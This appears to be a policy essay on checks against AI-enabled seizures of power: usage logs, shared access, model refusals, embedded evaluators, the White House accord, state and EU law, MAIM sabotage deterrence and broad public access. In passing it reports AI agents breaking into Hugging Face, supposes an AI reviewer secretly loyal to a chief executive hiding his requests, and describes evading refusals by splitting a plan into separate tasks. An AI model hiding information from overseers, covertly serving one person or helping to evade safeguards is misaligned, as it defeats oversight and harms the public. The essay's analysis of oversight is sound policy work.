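Unlike customers, an AI company's leaders can run a model without its filters, retrain it and delete the evidence. One remedy is to log every use of the strongest models, including the chief executive's, and store the log where nobody who appears in it can alter it. Investigators could then find out, for example, who had asked for a plan to take over a ministry.

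Logging prevents misuse only if someone reads the log in time, and there may be too much to read. METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. An AI reviewer secretly loyal to the chief executive could leave his requests out of its summary.

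A company can also ensure that no single person has unrestricted access to a model. Suppose 20 employees have access, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to misuse it. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 18 per cent. If every sensitive use needs two of them, the chance that at least two are willing is about 1.7 per cent. But this assumes that their choices are independent, which is unlikely if the chief executive appointed all 20 and asks them for help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who described the routes to an AI-enabled coup, therefore want several independent groups to have access to a project's best capabilities.

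The model itself could refuse to help someone seize power illegitimately. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to refuse such requests, even from Anthropic. These refusals could replace some of the protection that unwilling soldiers and officials provide today. However, a company can also train its model to comply, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. A plotter could also hide the purpose of his plan by splitting it into separate tasks, as the spies who used Claude did.

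A weakness of all three measures is that they rely on the company's managers to restrain themselves. Employees who object can lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three safety staff, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promises about outside evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff are a weak check on their employer unless someone outside the company can hear their concerns and protect them.

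### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators used to see a model only shortly before its release, too late to catch a problem like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They would also miss anything a company did with a model it never released.

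Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, and the evaluators behind the letter argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture's findings won't necessarily be biased, but it could lose a partner as well as a client if its report is unfavourable. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

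The companies and evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose any major redactions.

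On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
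| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

This is more access than outsiders had before, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would give an employee who suspected his boss good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

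Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Under the publishing terms he quotes, Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits an essential part of the agreement. That right makes it harder for OpenAI to present a restricted inspection as proof that there are no problems.

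The pilot has a more basic limitation as a check on unequal power, because its evaluators are looking for AI systems that misbehave. A model that helped an OpenAI executive seize power would be doing what its developer wanted, so it could pass a test of whether it works against the developer's intentions. Evaluators might notice such a plan in training data or monitoring records, but their published assignments don't include looking for one. A better assignment would also have them check who can use the strongest models without filters and whether any model favours a particular person.

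Wider access wouldn't make the answers certain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings.

### The White House accord and the law

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

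The board committee could be the most useful check on a chief executive, because directors can dismiss him, but it will be much less useful where he controls the board or most of the votes. The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or testing method. The signatories will develop standards among themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a concession in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI has cited the November pilot as support for its commitments under it. The accord places no limits on how the government may use AI.

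The law can compel an unwilling company to cooperate. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The courts have yet to test that claim. Illinois has an audit law, which can make outside review compulsory, though an auditor will still find only what they have the access and instructions to look for.

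The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. But a coup would probably involve either systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which the Act excludes, or models that a company uses purely for internal processes, which it largely leaves out.

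### Deterring a bid for sole control

A government with the strongest AI could ignore its own regulators. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states could restrain it by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build superintelligence for itself alone could end up dominating the others, or it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Both possibilities give its rivals a reason to disable the project, and a state that expects them to do so has less reason to start.

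The sabotage would escalate in steps. Rivals would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with malware. After that they could bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

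MAIM depends first on detection. Satellites can find a huge data centre, and burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. But satellites can't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or design a weapon. If one large AI project in 20 were a bid for dominance, and spies correctly flagged 90 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of ordinary projects, about two in three of the flagged projects would be ordinary. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to reduce such mistakes, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules, an idea they admit is speculative.

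Rivals might also have very little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues describe automated research that makes AI development ten times as fast. A government that took six months to discover the project and agree on a response would face five years' worth of normal progress. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Rival governments have no agreed way to tell ordinary automation from the start of a bid for dominance.

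The danger of escalation is greatest when one side misreads what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to tell each other in advance what steps they would take, and to build data centres far from cities. They also favour covert cyberattacks, which cause less diplomatic damage because they can pass for ordinary faults. But disguising attacks conflicts with the aim of making each side's actions clear. Engineers who blame a sabotaged training run on bad chips won't tell their government to stop, and if they suspect sabotage after every real fault, they could provoke a needless crisis.

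Whether the threat is credible depends on what carrying it out would cost. A state gains from an attack if

p × s × D > C

where p is the chance that the rival project would otherwise bring dominance, s is the chance that the attack stops it, D is the harm that dominance would do, and C is the expected cost of retaliation. If p is 10 per cent and s is 50 per cent, D has to be more than 20 times C. A deniable cyberattack could easily meet that condition. A missile strike on a country with nuclear weapons might not, since the retaliation could be as bad as the domination it was meant to prevent.

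The most believable attacks are therefore the mild ones, which may only delay a project. Unlike a city hit by a nuclear attack, a training run can be restored from a saved copy. MAIM looks more useful for buying time and pressing rivals to accept inspections than as a permanent balance of power, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. It also protects only states that can sabotage a superpower, so it offers small countries little and does nothing for people whose own government uses AI against them.

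### An agency, a joint project and an incident channel

The international organisation that Altman and Pachocki favour could slow development without sabotage. Inspectors working under a treaty could enter data centres legally, so detection would depend less on spies. Enforcement would still fall to governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report that a country has broken nuclear rules, but it has no army to enforce them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid.

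Several countries could go further and build the strongest systems together, in a project that supporters call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Members would have less reason to race, and each could see what the others were doing. However, the project would create a single holder of the strongest systems, which other checks are meant to prevent. Members could require several governments to approve each use of the strongest model, but the country hosting the computers might seize them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that policymakers have shown less interest in this idea. They compare it to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected.

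The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and continue talks on the technology, which the US announced after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported. The channel could help one government explain that a runaway AI agent was not a deliberate attack. This is a practical need, since an AI agent has already hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro. But a government could also use the channel to deny that it has a secret project. An agency with inspectors would be a much better check on sole control of the strongest systems, and the two governments could at least use the channel to start negotiating one.

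### Spreading power without spreading weapons

Altman and Pachocki argue that a good future can't be one in which a few institutions "control most of the capability and most of the upside". This is the best part of OpenAI's case for broad access. Evaluators, regulators and rival governments can all fail, and the public usually can't tell when they have. Broad access gives people some ability to check powerful institutions themselves. A reporter with a capable system could search a million leaked documents for evidence of corruption, and a small opposition party could examine a budget as closely as the finance ministry does. Neither task requires the system to help with a virus or a cyberattack. The case is weaker when one company hosts everyone's system, because that company can cut off its customers' access.

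Public computing would reduce that dependence. Governments or universities could own data centres and let researchers, small firms and charities run models there. Outside scientists could then test AI companies' claims without asking the companies for computing time. The operator would still decide who gets access, and a government could use that power to reward its friends, so it would be safer for an independent board to choose the users than for a minister to do it.

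Shared ownership of AI companies would spread their income. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an American fund that would receive shares from large companies and make payments to every adult citizen. If a fund owned a tenth of AI companies worth $10 trillion and earned 4 per cent a year, it would have $40 billion a year to distribute. That would be about $118 for each of 340 million Americans, but only $5 each if everyone on Earth had a share. The fund could also restrain the companies, but only if its shares carried votes and its trustees were independent enough to use them.

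Finally, a law could guarantee everyone access to a safe version of the best models. Besides covering price, it would need to require providers to give a reason for cutting someone off and allow an independent appeal, and to ban them from secretly making the model worse for a critic or competitor. Such a law would protect people from arbitrary exclusion while leaving dangerous biological and cyber capabilities restricted. It would not close the power gap in those fields, so the people with unrestricted models would still need watching.

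### Do rules against misuse strengthen the strong?

Every rule against individual misuse gives someone the job of enforcing it. Suppose a developer had to prove that a model posed minimal risk of serious harm before publishing its parameters. Few capable models could pass, because nobody can prove what strangers will do with a general-purpose tool. The companies that host closed models would lose their free competitors, leaving customers with no alternative to them. Identity checks would add a record of who had asked for what. A government can watch or threaten five companies far more easily than a million people with their own copies. On this view, measures that make it harder for an individual to commit mass murder also help a would-be tyrant, who could do more damage.

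Recent events support the objection. Public authorities have so far put firmer limits on some people without powerful AI than on some of those who have it. In June, the US government cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's strongest models with a single order. Under the new American policy on synthetic DNA, a scientist can lose funding for five years, while AI companies face no penalty for breaking the White House accord. The European and Californian laws both exempt important government uses.

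The objection applies to some rules more than others. Screening DNA orders reveals almost nothing about what people read or say, and gives officials little power over them. Checking the identity of everyone who uses a chatbot gives officials more power, and banning open-weight models gives even more to both officials and large companies. Legislators who take both misuse and concentrated power seriously would start with rules like DNA screening and demand much better evidence for the others.

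Failing to address misuse could also strengthen governments. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI-assisted massacre would probably produce similar demands for surveillance, and frightened legislators would have little time to write safeguards. It would be better to set limits beforehand, for example by requiring a court's permission to search a company's logs, applying the same access rules to officials as to everyone else, and giving new powers an expiry date. Expiry dates are easy to evade, however. Congress set several of the Patriot Act's powers to expire at the end of 2005 and then repeatedly renewed them. The power that the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk did not lapse until 2020.
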